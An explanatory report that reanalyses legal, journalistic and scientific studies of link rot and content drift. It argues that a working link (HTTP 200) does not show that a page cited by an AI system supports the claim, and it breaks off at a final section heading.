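# Why a working link does not show that an AI-cited source supports its claim

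## What does a citation promise, and what does a link check see?

Chatbots with web search, answer engines and deep research agents (AI systems that run many searches and then write a long report) attach web links to their statements as footnotes. *Perma*, a Harvard study of web links in legal writing (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014), describes the ideal citation as one that connects interested readers to what the author references, so that they can track it down, verify it and learn more. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) describes the same expectation in science, that other people can and should check the sources.

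An auditor can test an AI citation in two ways. A link check is an automated test of whether the cited web address returns a page, usually based on the status code that the web server sends with its reply. A support check tests whether the source's content backs the specific claim attached to it. Because a link check takes a second or two and requires no reading, while a support check requires a person or a model to compare the page with the claim, it is tempting to use the link check as a substitute.

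Suppose an AI report on a heart medicine contains the sentence "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30%", with a link to a page on a national health agency's website. The sentence and the page form a claim-source pair, which is what a support check judges. In this fictional example, the page summarises a year-long randomised trial in which 20 of every 100 patients on the older treatment went into hospital, compared with 14 of every 100 on the drug. Fourteen is 30% lower than 20, so the citation is sound in this version.

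### What happens when a program requests the address

The program looks up the server for the agency's domain name, opens a connection and sends a short request using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which defines several kinds of request. A GET request returns the page, while a HEAD request returns the same reply without the page's content. A link checker that uses HEAD can therefore finish its audit without receiving any of the document's text.

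The reply opens with a status code, a three-digit number that describes the result of the request. *RFC 9110 HTTP Semantics* (Fielding and colleagues, 2022), the standard that defines these codes, gives an example in which a command-line tool requests a small text file. The reply starts with "200 OK", continues with several lines about the file, including its length (51 bytes) and the date of its last change, and ends with the text itself. A simple link check keeps only the number. Zhang (2026) points out in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* that such checks treat a 200 as content and anything else as a failure.

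The first digit of a status code gives the class of the reply. In IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, codes in the 200s mean success, the 300s redirection, the 400s a client error and the 500s a server error. Codes in the 100s are interim messages and hardly matter here. The codes below are those a citation auditor is likely to meet, with meanings from Mozilla's web developer reference, *HTTP response status codes*.

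| Code | Meaning | What it leaves open about the agency page |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | What the reply contains |
| 301, 302 | The page has a new address, permanently (301) or temporarily (302) | Whether the new address leads to the same document |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses to give this client the page | Whether a person with a browser could read it |
| 404 Not Found | The server cannot find the page | Whether there ever was one, and whether it will come back |
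| 410 Gone | The page is permanently gone, with no forwarding address | Whether a copy survives elsewhere |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client sent too many requests in a given time | Whether a slower program would get the page |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance | Whether the page returns when the server does |

If no server answers at all, the program gets no code, and it has to record the silence in some way of its own.

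The error codes in this table also need interpretation. A 404 does not show whether a page is missing temporarily or permanently, and Mozilla's *404 Not Found* lists mistyped addresses among its common causes, along with pages moved or deleted without a redirect. Some servers also send a 404 instead of a 403 to hide a page's existence from visitors who lack permission to read it. A 410 is more informative because it implies that the page once existed, but website owners don't have to use it.

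A successful link check shows less than it seems to because of how the web is designed. For a GET request, a 200 means that the request succeeded and that the reply contains a "representation" of whatever the address identifies. Fielding and colleagues define a representation as information intended to reflect a past, current or desired state of that thing, which can be as changeable as "the current weather in Laguna Beach". An address for the weather returns different text every day, and each reply is a correct 200. The protocol does not record what an author cited, or when. For the agency page, the 200 therefore shows only that a server accepted a request for this address and answered it in the ordinary way.

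An auditor can learn slightly more from other parts of the reply. The standard encourages servers to send the date of the last change if they have one, and a program could compare that date with the date of the AI report. A newer date would be a clue at best, since the change may only have corrected a typo, but a check that stores only the status code doesn't record it.

### What the reader takes for granted

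A reader who trusts the link under the sentence about admissions assumes six separate things:

1. The address exists.
2. It delivers a page.
3. The page is the intended document.
4. Its content is what the author saw.
5. That content supports the claim.
6. The source is fit for the purpose.

Any of these can fail while everything above it on the list holds.

A language model can produce a fabricated link by combining the agency's real domain with a plausible path to a page that nobody ever published. Usually the agency's server will answer with a 404, and the link check will catch it. Some servers, however, send a 200 for a missing page, often along with an error notice or the site's homepage. This is called a soft 404, and it can be hard to recognise from the reply alone. Zhang found that a homepage served at a made-up path reads like a normal page, with nothing in its text to show that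 the program had asked for something else.

A link check can also be wrong about a real address. The agency's page may open in any browser but return a 403 to the program because the site blocks automated visitors, so the check counts a good citation as dead. The opposite error is just as possible. The server may return a 200 with a CAPTCHA, a consent notice in front of the text, or an empty frame that a browser would fill by running scripts. The check then passes the page without having received its text.

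A link can also return a full page that is the wrong one. Suppose the agency has reorganised its website and now redirects every old address to the homepage. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig describe how this happened to documents from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which human rights scholars had cited on the United Nations website. In 2001 the tribunal moved to its own domain, and each document's old address then led to the tribunal's homepage. A program that follows such a redirect gets a 200 response. Domains also change owners. A 2011 United States Supreme Court opinion cited a web page that was later replaced by a message about that opinion and the transience of online information.

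The right document can also change under the same address. Suppose the agency adds a second year of trial data, and the page, with its old title, now shows a fall of 18%. A reader would conclude that the AI system misread its source, although it copied the earlier figure correctly. In a real example from the Harvard study, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting updated the number of stations on its website without dating the change, so the page conflicted with a figure in a 2009 Supreme Court opinion. Settling such a case requires a snapshot, which is a dated copy of the page in a web archive. AI systems complicate this further, because "what the author saw" means whatever text the system had when it produced the sentence. That could be a page fetched moments earlier, an older stored copy, or nothing.

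A cited page can fail to support a claim even if the page has never changed. The 30% fall in admissions may apply only to patients over 75, with a fall of 12% in the trial as a whole. The figure may instead refer to days spent in hospital. Or it may come from comparing the years before and after the drug's approval, with no control group, in which case the AI system added the causal claim that the drug "cut" admissions. In each case, the link opens a genuine page on the right topic that contains the figure "30%", so a program that searched for the number would also pass the citation. Archiving the page would not help, because the citation was wrong from the start.

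The remaining question is fitness, which depends on the claim as well as the page. The page may state the 30% plainly but be an agency notice that passed on the manufacturer's press release months before anyone published the trial. It would be a poor source for a reader who wanted an independent assessment. The same notice would be a good source for the sentence "The manufacturer reported a 30% fall in admissions".

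A status code helps show whether the address exists and, less reliably, whether it delivers a page. A redirect can hint that the document is the wrong one. The code gives no information about the rest of the list.

### Link rot, content drift and reference rot

Some of these assumptions used to hold because sources were printed. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig observe that it is practically impossible to alter a story in every library's copy of an old newspaper, but trivial to alter the online edition. Researchers studying the consequences developed terms for them well before AI systems began citing sources. The most careful set of terms comes from the Hiberlink project, in which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Edinburgh studied web links in scientific articles.

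Klein and colleagues define link rot as what happens when the thing behind an address ceases to exist, so the link no longer leads to the cited content. In content drift, the address still works but its content changes, sometimes so much that the page no longer represents what the author cited. Together, the two are called reference rot. In the fictional pair, the agency's deletion of the page would be link rot, and the revision from 30% to 18% would be content drift.

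Drift is a matter of degree. *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) describes content that becomes "less and less representative" of the original. A new menu bar on the agency page would not affect the claim about admissions. The pace of drift also varies enormously. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) shows archived copies of the IceCube neutrino observatory's homepage from May and August 2009. An article citing the homepage was published between those dates, and both the content and layout changed dramatically from one copy to the next. The paper also shows an astronomy page in Hawaii that looked exactly the same after 19 years.

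The most important difference for auditing is that link rot is easier to notice than content drift. Jones and colleagues note that a reader who encounters link rot gets an error message, an explicit sign that something is missing. A reader who follows a link to drifted content has no way to tell whether the page has changed. A program that checks only status codes cannot detect the change either, and it also misses the odd sentence or recent date that might make a human reader suspicious.

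The 2014 Harvard study uses these terms more loosely. In its introduction, "reference rot" means only links that still work but no longer lead to the cited information, which is close to content drift. A few paragraphs later, the term covers every link that fails to produce the original material, including dead ones, and the study's headline figures use this broader meaning. A footnote credits the distinction to the Los Alamos team. From here on, this report uses "reference rot" in the Hiberlink sense.

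All three terms describe ways that a once-good citation can fail. It was fair to assume that the law journals' citations were good at first, since editors check them at length before publication. The Harvard study relied on that process to work out what each link had originally shown. The same assumption can't be made about AI citations. A fabricated link cannot rot because it never led to a page, and a page that never supported the claim makes the citation misleading even if the page hasn't changed. Rates of decay therefore measure only part of what can go wrong with an AI system's links.

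### Support and truth

The usual starting point for defining "supports" is *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin and colleagues, Computational Linguistics, 2023). They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if, roughly, an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". For the fictional pair, that sentence is "According to the agency page, the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%."

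The definition takes the statement in its context and at a particular time. "The drug" has no meaning unless the surrounding report names it, and a percentage may need a population and a period. Rashkin and colleagues therefore ask human raters first whether they can understand the statement, and only then whether the source supports it. Some inference is unavoidable. If the agency page gives only the two counts, 20 and 14 per 100, most people would still accept the test sentence after some simple arithmetic. If the page gave admissions for each hospital separately, and readers had to weight them by size to get the 30%, they would probably start to disagree about whether the page supports the claim or only contains the data needed to calculate it.

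The words "according to" also make support a separate question from truth. Suppose the agency made an error in its table and the real fall was 10%. The AI report's sentence is then false, although the page fully supports it. Now suppose the page covers only the drug's side effects, but a large trial published elsewhere did find a 30% fall in admissions. The sentence is then true, but its citation is useless because a reader who follows the link can't verify the claim there. An audit that compares claims with cited pages would correctly pass the sentence in the first case and fail it in the second, because it measures whether readers can find the claim on the linked page.

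## What happened to the web links in court opinions and law journals?

Legal footnotes can be used to measure how many citation problems a status code fails to detect. *Perma*, the 2014 Harvard study, covers web links in three Harvard journals and in all published opinions of the United States Supreme Court. The team first checked the links automatically. Research assistants then opened many of them in a browser and compared each page with the footnote that cited it.

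This comparison works because a legal footnote specifies what the reader should find. *Baze v. Rees*, a 2008 Supreme Court case on lethal injection, cites an article on animal euthanasia by author, title, journal, page and year as well as by web address. In *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation*, Liebler and Liebert (2013) looked up the cited passage, on the use of paralysing drugs in executions, and found it in both the online draft and the printed article. Anyone who opens the link later knows which document and sentence to look for. Given the editors' checks, material missing from a law journal's link has probably disappeared since publication.

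Checking a linked page against the footnote that cites it is still less reliable than checking it against a snapshot of the page as it was when cited. The online draft of the euthanasia article was updated in November 2008, seven months after the Court's decision. Because the cited passage survived, a reviewer would pass the citation without noticing what else had changed. The Harvard results also depend on individual judgement, since only one assistant assessed each link. For the journals, the team tended to record material as missing when the assistant couldn't tell whether it was still there, which slightly raises the failure rate.

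### The Supreme Court's 555 links

In June 2013 the team extracted 555 links from the Court's opinions, the earliest from a 1996 case. A program recorded the status code for each link. Over the next two days, the assistants opened every link that had returned code 200.

| Reply to the program | What the assistant found | Links | Share of 555 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply from a server | Not opened | 56 | 10.1% |
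| 404 | Not opened | 136 | 24.5% |
| 403 | Not opened | 6 | 1.1% |
| Other codes | Not opened | 4 | 0.7% |
| 200 | The cited material | 277 | 49.9% |
| 200 | A redirect, typically to the site's homepage | 32 | 5.8% |
| 200 | A soft 404 | 29 | 5.2% |
| 200 | An updated page without the cited material | 5 | 0.9% |
| 200 | A blank page | 3 | 0.5% |
| 200 | Another problem | 7 | 1.3% |

So 277 links still led to the cited material and 278 did not. The text of *Perma* swaps the two shares, giving 49.9% as the proportion that "no longer had the cited material" when the table makes it 50.1%. The slip is harmless because the halves are almost equal. The text also puts the share of 200s that still led to the material at 76%, whereas 277 out of 353 is 78.5%. (By coincidence or not, 76 is the number of 200s that failed.)

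If every link that did not return a 200 was dead, a link check catches 202 of the 278 failures, or about 73%, and misses the other 76. More than one in five of the links that returned a 200 no longer led to what the Court had cited. The assumption favors the link check, because the assistants did not open the 202 links to see whether any worked for a person. But the team considered errors and missing replies to be almost always a sign of link rot, with temporary outages as the exception.

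Most of the 76 hidden failures were fairly crude. Redirects and soft 404s accounted for 61 of them, which the team called "link rot in disguise". For example, after an overhaul of the White House website, links to press releases from the early 2000s all led to the press office's home page. A person looking for a particular release would notice immediately, and a program could at least flag that the final address differed from the requested one. Only five failures came from pages that looked fine but had lost the cited material in an update. That number doesn't measure content drift among the Court's sources, because a page could change a great deal and still pass if the cited information remained.

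The replaced page from the 2011 opinion was at ssnat.com, which Justice Samuel Alito had cited in a case about violent video games. The domain's new owner put up a mock error message, which The New York Times quoted in *In Supreme Court Opinions, Web Links to Nowhere* (2013): "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?" The message imitates a 404 error, but a server would ordinarily deliver a page like this with a 200 status. The same article reported that 49% of the hyperlinks in the Court's decisions "no longer work". Nearly 64% of them did work in the sense that a link check measures.

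### Where the "more than 70%" for law journals comes from

*Perma* reports that more than 70% of the links in the journals no longer produced the information originally cited. This is the study's best-known figure. Szydlowski (2014), in *A Dead Link or a Final Resting Place*, applied it to law review citations in general, writing "as many as 70 percent", and the North Carolina Bar Association was still repeating it in 2025. The study's own tables, however, point to a considerably lower figure.

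In September 2012 the team collected 13,697 links from the *Harvard Law Review*, the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* (JOLT) and the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, going back to the late 1990s. About 65% returned a 200. There were too many to open by hand, so the team drew a separate random sample for each common status code, large enough for a 5% margin of error, and took every link with a rare code. This is a sensible way to learn what each code means, but it over-represents links that returned errors. For the *Harvard Law Review*, the assistants opened one in five links that had returned a 404 but only one in eleven that had returned a 200. Across the three journals, links with a 200 made up only about 37% of the sample.

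The published shares of intact links (26.8% for the *Harvard Law Review*, 34.2% for JOLT and 29.9% for the *Human Rights Journal*) describe this lopsided sample. The sample did not have the roughly 60% share of links returning a 200 that the team assumed, which explains much of why the team found the results "much lower than expected".

The corrected share of a journal's links that are intact equals the share that returned a 200 times the share of hand-checked 200s that still led to the cited material. For the *Harvard Law Review*, this is 65.2% times 67.7%, or 44.2%. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig did not publish this calculation, so the last column below is calculated from the appendices of *Perma*.

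| Journal | Links | Returned a 200 | Hand-checked 200s still good | Published share intact | Recalculated share intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Law Review* | 5,911 | 65.2% | 237 of 350 (67.7%) | 26.8% | 44.2% |
| JOLT | 5,428 | 66.8% | 228 of 348 (65.5%) | 34.2% | 43.8% |
| *Human Rights Journal* | 2,358 | 59.9% | 195 of 303 (64.4%) | 29.9% | 38.5% |

Anyone repeating the calculation should use the appendices, because a table in the main text swaps the status codes of the *Harvard Law Review* and JOLT. The appendices are right because the assistants opened 122 JOLT links that had returned a 403, and the main-text table lists only 78 such links for that journal.

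Across the three journals, about 43% of links were intact and 57% were broken or changed. Sampling error adds roughly three points either way for each journal. Treating every link that did not return a 200 as dead adds further uncertainty. JOLT's published share implies that about 345 links in its sample were good, yet only 228 of those had returned a 200. The rest apparently gave the program an error and then opened normally for the assistant. The study does not explain the difference, but servers that refused a program and accepted a browser may account for part of it. Even if all such links in the three journals had been 404s, the case that would raise the intact share most, that share would be about 48%. The tables therefore support a failure rate between 52% and 57%, before sampling error.

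This is better for the journals than the famous figure, but it doesn't strengthen the case for link checks. On the same assumption as for the Court, checking status codes would have caught only about six in ten of the journals' failures. Of the failures that returned a 200, about half were redirects, about a quarter were soft 404s, and about one in seven were updated pages. The *Human Rights Journal* had the highest share of redirects, which fits its many links to the Yugoslavia tribunal's old addresses.

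### Why an earlier count of Supreme Court links found only 29%

A year before the Harvard study appeared, Liebler and Liebert searched the Lexis legal database for web citations in Supreme Court opinions. They found 430 links in 144 cases, up to the term that ended in 2010, and classed 29% as invalid. The Harvard team gave three main reasons why its own figure, 50%, was higher. Liebler and Liebert counted as invalid only the links that returned an error page, without checking whether the working ones still led to the cited material. They also tested earlier, and the Harvard data included two more terms.

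The Harvard counts allow a rough split of the 21-percentage-point gap between the two studies. The link check alone found that 202 of 555 links, or 36%, did not return a 200. This check is the closest match to the earlier method, so about 7 points of the gap come from the later date, the extra terms and other differences in the data. The remaining 14 or so come from opening the pages. Most of the rise from 29% to 50% therefore reflects a different test rather than a rapid worsening.

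The two studies also differ on whether older links fail more often. Liebler and Liebert found no clear relationship between how long ago a link was cited and whether it still worked, while the Harvard team found more failures among older journal links. Checking the same documents over time gives more convincing evidence. The Chesapeake Project, a group of law libraries that archives online legal material, re-examined a fixed sample of 579 items every year. Liebler and Liebert report that 8.3% of the links were dead in 2008, 14.3% in 2009, 27.6% in 2010, 30.4% in 2011 and 37.7% in 2012. The figure was 44% in the project's 2013 report. Liebler and Liebert's study of the Court had only 430 links, relatively few of them from the early years, so it could easily have missed such a trend.

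Age also makes overall rates hard to compare. A count from the 2001–02 term, which Liebler and Liebert cite, found that 36% of the Court's web citations had become unavailable, but there were only 25 citations in total. A 2006 study found 15.5%. The rate was presumably lower because justices were adding new links faster than old ones stopped working, and newer links are less likely to have failed.

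Some legal links were faulty because the addresses were written incorrectly. Liebler found many such errors in a follow-up that took each link from the slip opinion (the Court's preliminary release). Commercial databases add more errors. At the time of the 2013 study, Westlaw inserted a space after every full stop, including those inside web addresses. A program that requests a damaged address may receive a 404 even though the real page is still online, and a tally of status codes would count that as link rot.

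The Court has long kept paper copies of the web pages it cites, but a reader had to visit or write to an office to see them. Its website now has a page called *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*. Because web addresses may change or disappear, the Court tries to provide PDF copies of cited material there. The Harvard team's remedy was Perma.cc, a service that saves a page when an author cites it.

### Two million links in the New York Times

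The legal counts are more than a decade old, and later work has studied other fields. A doctoral researcher writing in Information Today in 2024 noted the earlier focus on law and described a dataset of 2,500 scholarly articles sorted by discipline. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021), the largest successor to the Harvard study, examined 2,283,445 external links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019.

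They concentrated on the 72% of links that were "deep", meaning they led to a specific page rather than to a site such as ibm.com. A script requested each address and recorded status codes, redirects and failures to connect. By this test, a quarter of the deep links were dead. The share of dead links rose almost linearly with age: 6% of those from 2018, 43% of those from 2008 and 72% of those from 1998. Age also explains much of the difference between sections of the newspaper. Sports had a rot rate of 36%, compared with 13% for The Upshot, a data-driven section, but the average Sports link was more than twice as old.

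The script did slightly more than a plain link check. It counted a deep link as dead if the link redirected to the site's homepage, which would have caught many of the disguised failures in the legal data. It counted other redirects as intact, so an old press release that redirected to a press office's page further inside the same site would have passed. The script did not check for soft 404s, so Zittrain and colleagues call their link rot figures lower bounds.

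Next, the authors and library staff opened 4,500 links that the script had labelled intact and read them alongside the original articles. They marked a link as drifted if it no longer led to the information the article had referred to. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* reports that 13% of the sample had drifted. The share was 4% for links published in 2019 and 25% for those from 2009. Drift is harder to judge in journalism than in law, because reporters often add a link as further reading without saying exactly what the reader should find there.

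Combining the two results gives another rough measure of how many failed links an automated check catches. If 25% of links were dead and 13% of the remaining 75% had drifted, then about 35% failed, and the script found roughly seven in ten of those. That is close to the Supreme Court figure, but partly by chance. The script's homepage rule helped it catch more failures, and the hand-checked sample covered only the most recent 11 years, so its pages had had less time to change. A plain status test on the whole collection would probably have caught a smaller share.

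The failures that remained were of a different kind from the Court's. About 1% of the drifted links led to domains that had changed hands, as ssnat.com had. In the other 99%, the page had undergone a significant update. Government sites are especially prone to this, and Zittrain and colleagues point to whitehouse.gov, which keeps its address while each new administration changes its content and structure. Deep links to government and university sites also had higher rates of link rot than others, despite the permanence of the institutions. (Liebler and Liebert had found no difference between government and other links in their much smaller collection.)

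A 2008 article about a congressional race in Staten Island shows how ordinary such a failure can be. It mentioned a New York City Council member and linked to his page on the council's website. When the researchers followed the link, it led to the page of the member who by then represented the district. The server worked and the page was up to date, but a reviewer could discover that it was about a different politician only by going back to the article.

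## How much do cited pages change while their links still work?

Reviewers who checked legal and newspaper links by hand could use the citing text to work out what each page should show. Scientific articles often provide much less information. For example, an article may mention a piece of software and link to the project's homepage. A reader who opens the link three years later still finds a homepage, but it may be very different. To see what has changed, a researcher needs a copy from when the page was cited, and usually nobody saved one on purpose.

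A web archive may have saved a copy of the cited page by chance. Klein and colleagues used such copies in a 2014 study of links in more than 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012. The articles came from arXiv (a repository of preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science), the publisher Elsevier, and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. They excluded links to other journal articles, since permanent identifiers are supposed to keep those links working and a published PDF seldom changes. That left just over a million links to project sites, software, blogs and other web pages. They checked whether each link still worked and whether any web archive held a snapshot from within 14 days of the article's publication.

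The team concluded that one in five articles suffered from reference rot, or seven in ten of those that had such links. A summary by project members on Social Science Space (2015) puts link rot for articles published in 2012 at 13% for arXiv, 22% for Elsevier and 14% for PubMed Central. The team did not compare any texts, so none of these figures measures how much the surviving pages had changed. The 14-day rule only made it likely that a snapshot resembled what the author saw.

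### Reconstructing what the author saw

Jones and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same links. They searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before each article's publication and the first one after it. If the two were identical, the page had presumably not changed in between, so either copy would show what the author had cited. (The publication date stands in for the date of the author's visit, which articles don't record consistently.) The IceCube homepage fails this test because its May and August snapshots differ completely. When the snapshots matched, the team compared the one closer to publication with the live page in August 2015.

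| Stage | Links remaining |
|---|---|
| Links to ordinary web pages in the articles | 1,059,742 |
| Usable snapshots from both before and after publication | 680,136 |
| Comparable text in both snapshots | 648,253 |
| The two snapshots identical on four measures of similarity | 313,591 |
| A live page with comparable text in August 2015 | 241,091 |
| Live page identical to the snapshot | 57,026 |

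The matching snapshots cover about 30% of the original links. To check whether requiring a perfect score on all four measures was sensible, Jones and colleagues took 120,734 pairs of snapshots for which the original server's records indicated no change. Almost 99% of those pairs scored 100 on every measure. Requiring a perfect score on only one measure would have kept 413,918 links, but with less certainty about what the citing authors had seen.

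Of the 241,091 live pages, 23.65% were unchanged. The remaining 76.35% are the "three out of four" in the paper's subtitle.

### Birds, cats and cake

Whether a page counts as changed depends on the four measures, which Jones and colleagues each scaled from 0 to 100. They illustrate the measures by comparing "birds eat cats" with two other sentences.

| Measure | What it compares | "cats eat birds" | "birds eat cake" |
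|---|---|---|---|
| Simhash | Fingerprints built from short pieces of the text | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Jaccard | The sets of different characters in the two texts | 100 | 90.9 |
| Sørensen-Dice | The same sets, with a different formula | 100 | 95.2 |
| Cosine | The words in the two texts, in any order | 100 | 50.3 |
| Average | | 91.8 | 77.5 |

Simhash reduces each text to 64 bits, and the score is the share of bits that match. The score is 43 out of 64 for "cats eat birds" and 47 out of 64 for "birds eat cake".

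The Jaccard score is the number of different characters that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either text. The phrase "birds eat cats" contains ten different characters, counting the space, and "birds eat cake" contains the same ten plus a *k*, so their score is 10/11, or 90.9%. The Sørensen-Dice score is twice the number of shared characters, divided by the sum of the number of different characters in each text, which gives 20/21, or 95.2%. Neither score depends on how often a character occurs or where.

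Cosine similarity compares the words in two texts, and the software the team used gives more weight to a word that occurs in only one of them. With its standard settings, "birds" and "eat" each have a weight of 1, while "cats" and "cake" each have a weight of about 1.405. The score is 2/(2 + 1.405²), or 50.3 out of 100. Swapping the birds and the cats has no effect because the words are the same.

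Jones and colleagues average the four scores to describe how far a page has drifted. By this measure, the sentence that reverses who eats whom is closer to the original than the one about cake, though a reader checking a citation about the diet of birds would accept neither.

### What "three out of four" counts

Almost any difference in the extracted text makes a page count as drifted, even a new menu item or a copyright line that changes from 2012 to 2015. The 76% is therefore a good estimate of how many pages no longer have exactly the text the author saw, but it is little help in estimating how many had lost the information the author cited them for.

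Jones and colleagues also give figures for a more lenient test, which accepts an average score above 80. Of the links in articles from 2012, about 60% for Elsevier and PubMed Central and 70% for arXiv still worked and passed this test, compared with about 25% whose pages were identical. For articles from 2009, about 40% passed for Elsevier and PubMed Central and 60% for arXiv. These figures do not show that most of the drift was cosmetic, even on recent pages.

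The scale doesn't justify that conclusion, because two of the four measures compare only sets of characters. Two long English pages will usually both contain the whole alphabet, all ten digits and the common punctuation marks, so they will score close to 100 on Jaccard and Sørensen-Dice even if they are about different subjects. The average then exceeds 80 if the other two scores total more than about 120, for example 65 and 60, so a page could lose much of its content and still pass.

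A high score doesn't guarantee that a page still supports the claim, either. Suppose the fictional agency page on the heart medicine has 500 words, and the agency changes the fall in admissions from 30% to 18%. The page has other numbers and dates, so the set of characters stays the same and two of the scores remain at 100. Even if no word on the page occurred twice, the cosine score would be 499/(499 + 1.405²), or 99.6. The simhash would probably change by one or two bits, each lowering its score by 1.6 points. The average would be about 99, even though the page would no longer support the claim. Changing only the year in the copyright line would produce almost the same score, but the page would still support the claim.

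*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) describes public health datasets in which the word "gender" was changed to "sex". The affected data included surveys of tobacco use and nutrition, and figures on deaths from stroke. In one dataset, the log that should have recorded modifications was still empty on 1 May. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, the researchers compared more than 200 federal datasets with archived versions and found that nearly half had changed between January and March, mostly by this substitution. The substitution doesn't affect a claim about total deaths. But if a survey asked people for their gender, a paper that describes its results by gender now cites a table labelled "sex", and a reader who checks the link may think the paper's author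 misread the table.

How much a change matters also depends on why the author added the link. About a third of the million links led to a site's front page, and the most common link, which appeared 6,697 times, was to the homepage of the statistics software R. A link added to credit the software still does so after the news items on that page change. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that drift may do less harm to such references than to references for specific content. They say that finding out would require asking authors what they had intended and readers whether the current page still served that purpose.

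Some of the measured drift was probably also link rot. The team's program followed up to 50 redirects, and the paper describes no test for soft 404s, so a deleted page whose address redirected to the site's homepage would have counted as a page with changed text.

### Which pages could be measured

The method only works for pages that an archive captured before and after publication and that did not change between the captures. It excludes 334,662 of the 648,253 links with comparable snapshots because their snapshots differed. Those pages were already changing around publication, and most presumably kept changing. Excluding them makes the sample more stable than the links as a whole, so 76% may underestimate textual change.

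The selection also favours pages that archives visit often. A page with weekly snapshots has to stay the same for only a few days to qualify, while a page with one snapshot a year has to stay the same for months. Frequent visits probably go mostly to well-known sites, whose homepages may change more than an obscure data table. This bias could push the estimate in the opposite direction, and the published figures don't show how large it is. Jones and colleagues extend their drift rate to the links without matching snapshots and estimate that 83% of all links they could process have reference rot, but they call the assumption behind that figure unverifiable.

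The strict definition of drift counts every edited page as a failure, which makes a link check look very poor. Among the links with matching snapshots, 67,071 returned no live page and 184,065 led to changed text. A link check catches only the first group, or 27% of the failures, compared with about 73% in the hand check of Supreme Court footnotes. The two collections differ in other ways, but much of this gap must come from the strict definition.

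Larger studies avoid the difficulty by counting only the pages that disappear. The best-known recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). Pew sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a service that regularly copies large parts of the web, with about 90,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of the whole sample and 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone. To avoid counting pages that merely blocked its program, Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes. Pew notes that information can also become inaccessible when a page's content changes, but it didn't measure this. The study therefore doesn't show whether the remaining 62% of pages from 2013 still had their original content.

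Newer figures have the same limit. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), researchers looked up Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine. About 26% were dead, but the archive held copies of well over half of those, so only one address in ten had vanished completely. The post also mentions a study of 27.3 million addresses going back to 1996, of which about 65% were dead in 2023. Some repositories that institutions set up to preserve research are dead too. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) classify more than a fifth of European repositories as dead and find about 12,000 scholarly works that refer to or use content from them.

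In the Internet Archive's figures, 18% of addresses still worked but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Drift is hardest to measure for this group, because if one of the pages changes, there may be no way to find out what it used to contain. Even an archived copy is not always enough, since it may date from years before or after the citation.

### Looking for the passage instead of the page

It is easier to check whether a page still contains the relevant words if someone saved them. Hypothes.is, a tool for highlighting and commenting on web pages, stores the exact words that readers highlight. For *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2015) searched the live pages for those words. In December 2014, for example, a reader highlighted "Scientific feedback for Climate Change information online" on the homepage of a project that reviews climate journalism.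 By August 2015, the homepage still opened but the phrase was gone.

The team could test 20,133 highlights. Of these, 18,167 were on pages that returned a 200 and that the team had not identified as soft 404s, and the highlighted words were still there in 15,773 cases. So about 13% of the highlighted passages were missing from working pages. The true share is probably a little lower, because the program sometimes failed to extract text from a PDF or from a page that required a login. But the tool had existed for less than three years, and many of the pages were stable academic ones, including a site with the works of Shakespeare. On older or more typical pages, a larger share of the highlighted passages would presumably have been missing.

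In total, 4,360 passages were missing, on working and dead pages together. A plain status check would have flagged 1,776 of them, or 41%.

Other studies that measure drift by checking for relevant content also find much less than 76%. Columbia Journalism Review reported drift in only a quarter of the working New York Times links from 2009. Those links were about as old as many of the links in the scientific articles, so age alone can't explain the difference. Zhang checked whether live pages still supported the claims in a set of AI answers and found a drift rate of 5.8%. The rate would have appeared to be 21.9% if every HTTP 200 response had been counted as the cited page.

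Doctoral theses fall in between. In *Reference Rot in the Repository*, Massicotte and Botter (2017) compared cited pages with snapshots and reported that 492 of 990 working links, about half, led to pages that had changed. But they found snapshots for only 77% of the links, roughly 760. If they could judge only those, the rate was nearer 65%.

Versions of a cited passage are unusually easy to compare in law, because a citation to a statute names the section and the state records when each version was in force. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of test questions on Thai law, uses this information to find court citations that have gone out of date. For each cited section, a program retrieves the version in force on the day of the court's decision and the version in force on 1 September 2026. It then compares their content hashes, short codes calculated from the text that change if the text does. A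 section with two different hashes counts as amended, and a section that no longer exists counts as repealed. Amendments elsewhere in the same law don't affect the result.

Hashing only the cited section removes the menus and copyright lines from the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the meaning changed. The hash changes whether someone corrects a comma or doubles a prison sentence. Searching for exact words has a similar weakness. If the agency rewrites "cut hospital admissions by 30%" as "reduced hospital admissions by 30%", the search fails even though the page still supports the claim. The search can also succeed when the page no longer supports the claim. The old sentence may remain under a new notice that the researchers have withdrawn the trial's result, or in a section that now covers only patients over 75.

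An auditor therefore has to compare the cited passage, and any context needed to understand it, in the snapshot and on the live page, then check whether each version supports the claim. If the snapshot supports the claim but the live page doesn't, the citation has drifted in a way that matters to the reader.

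## What does a "200 OK" response contain today?

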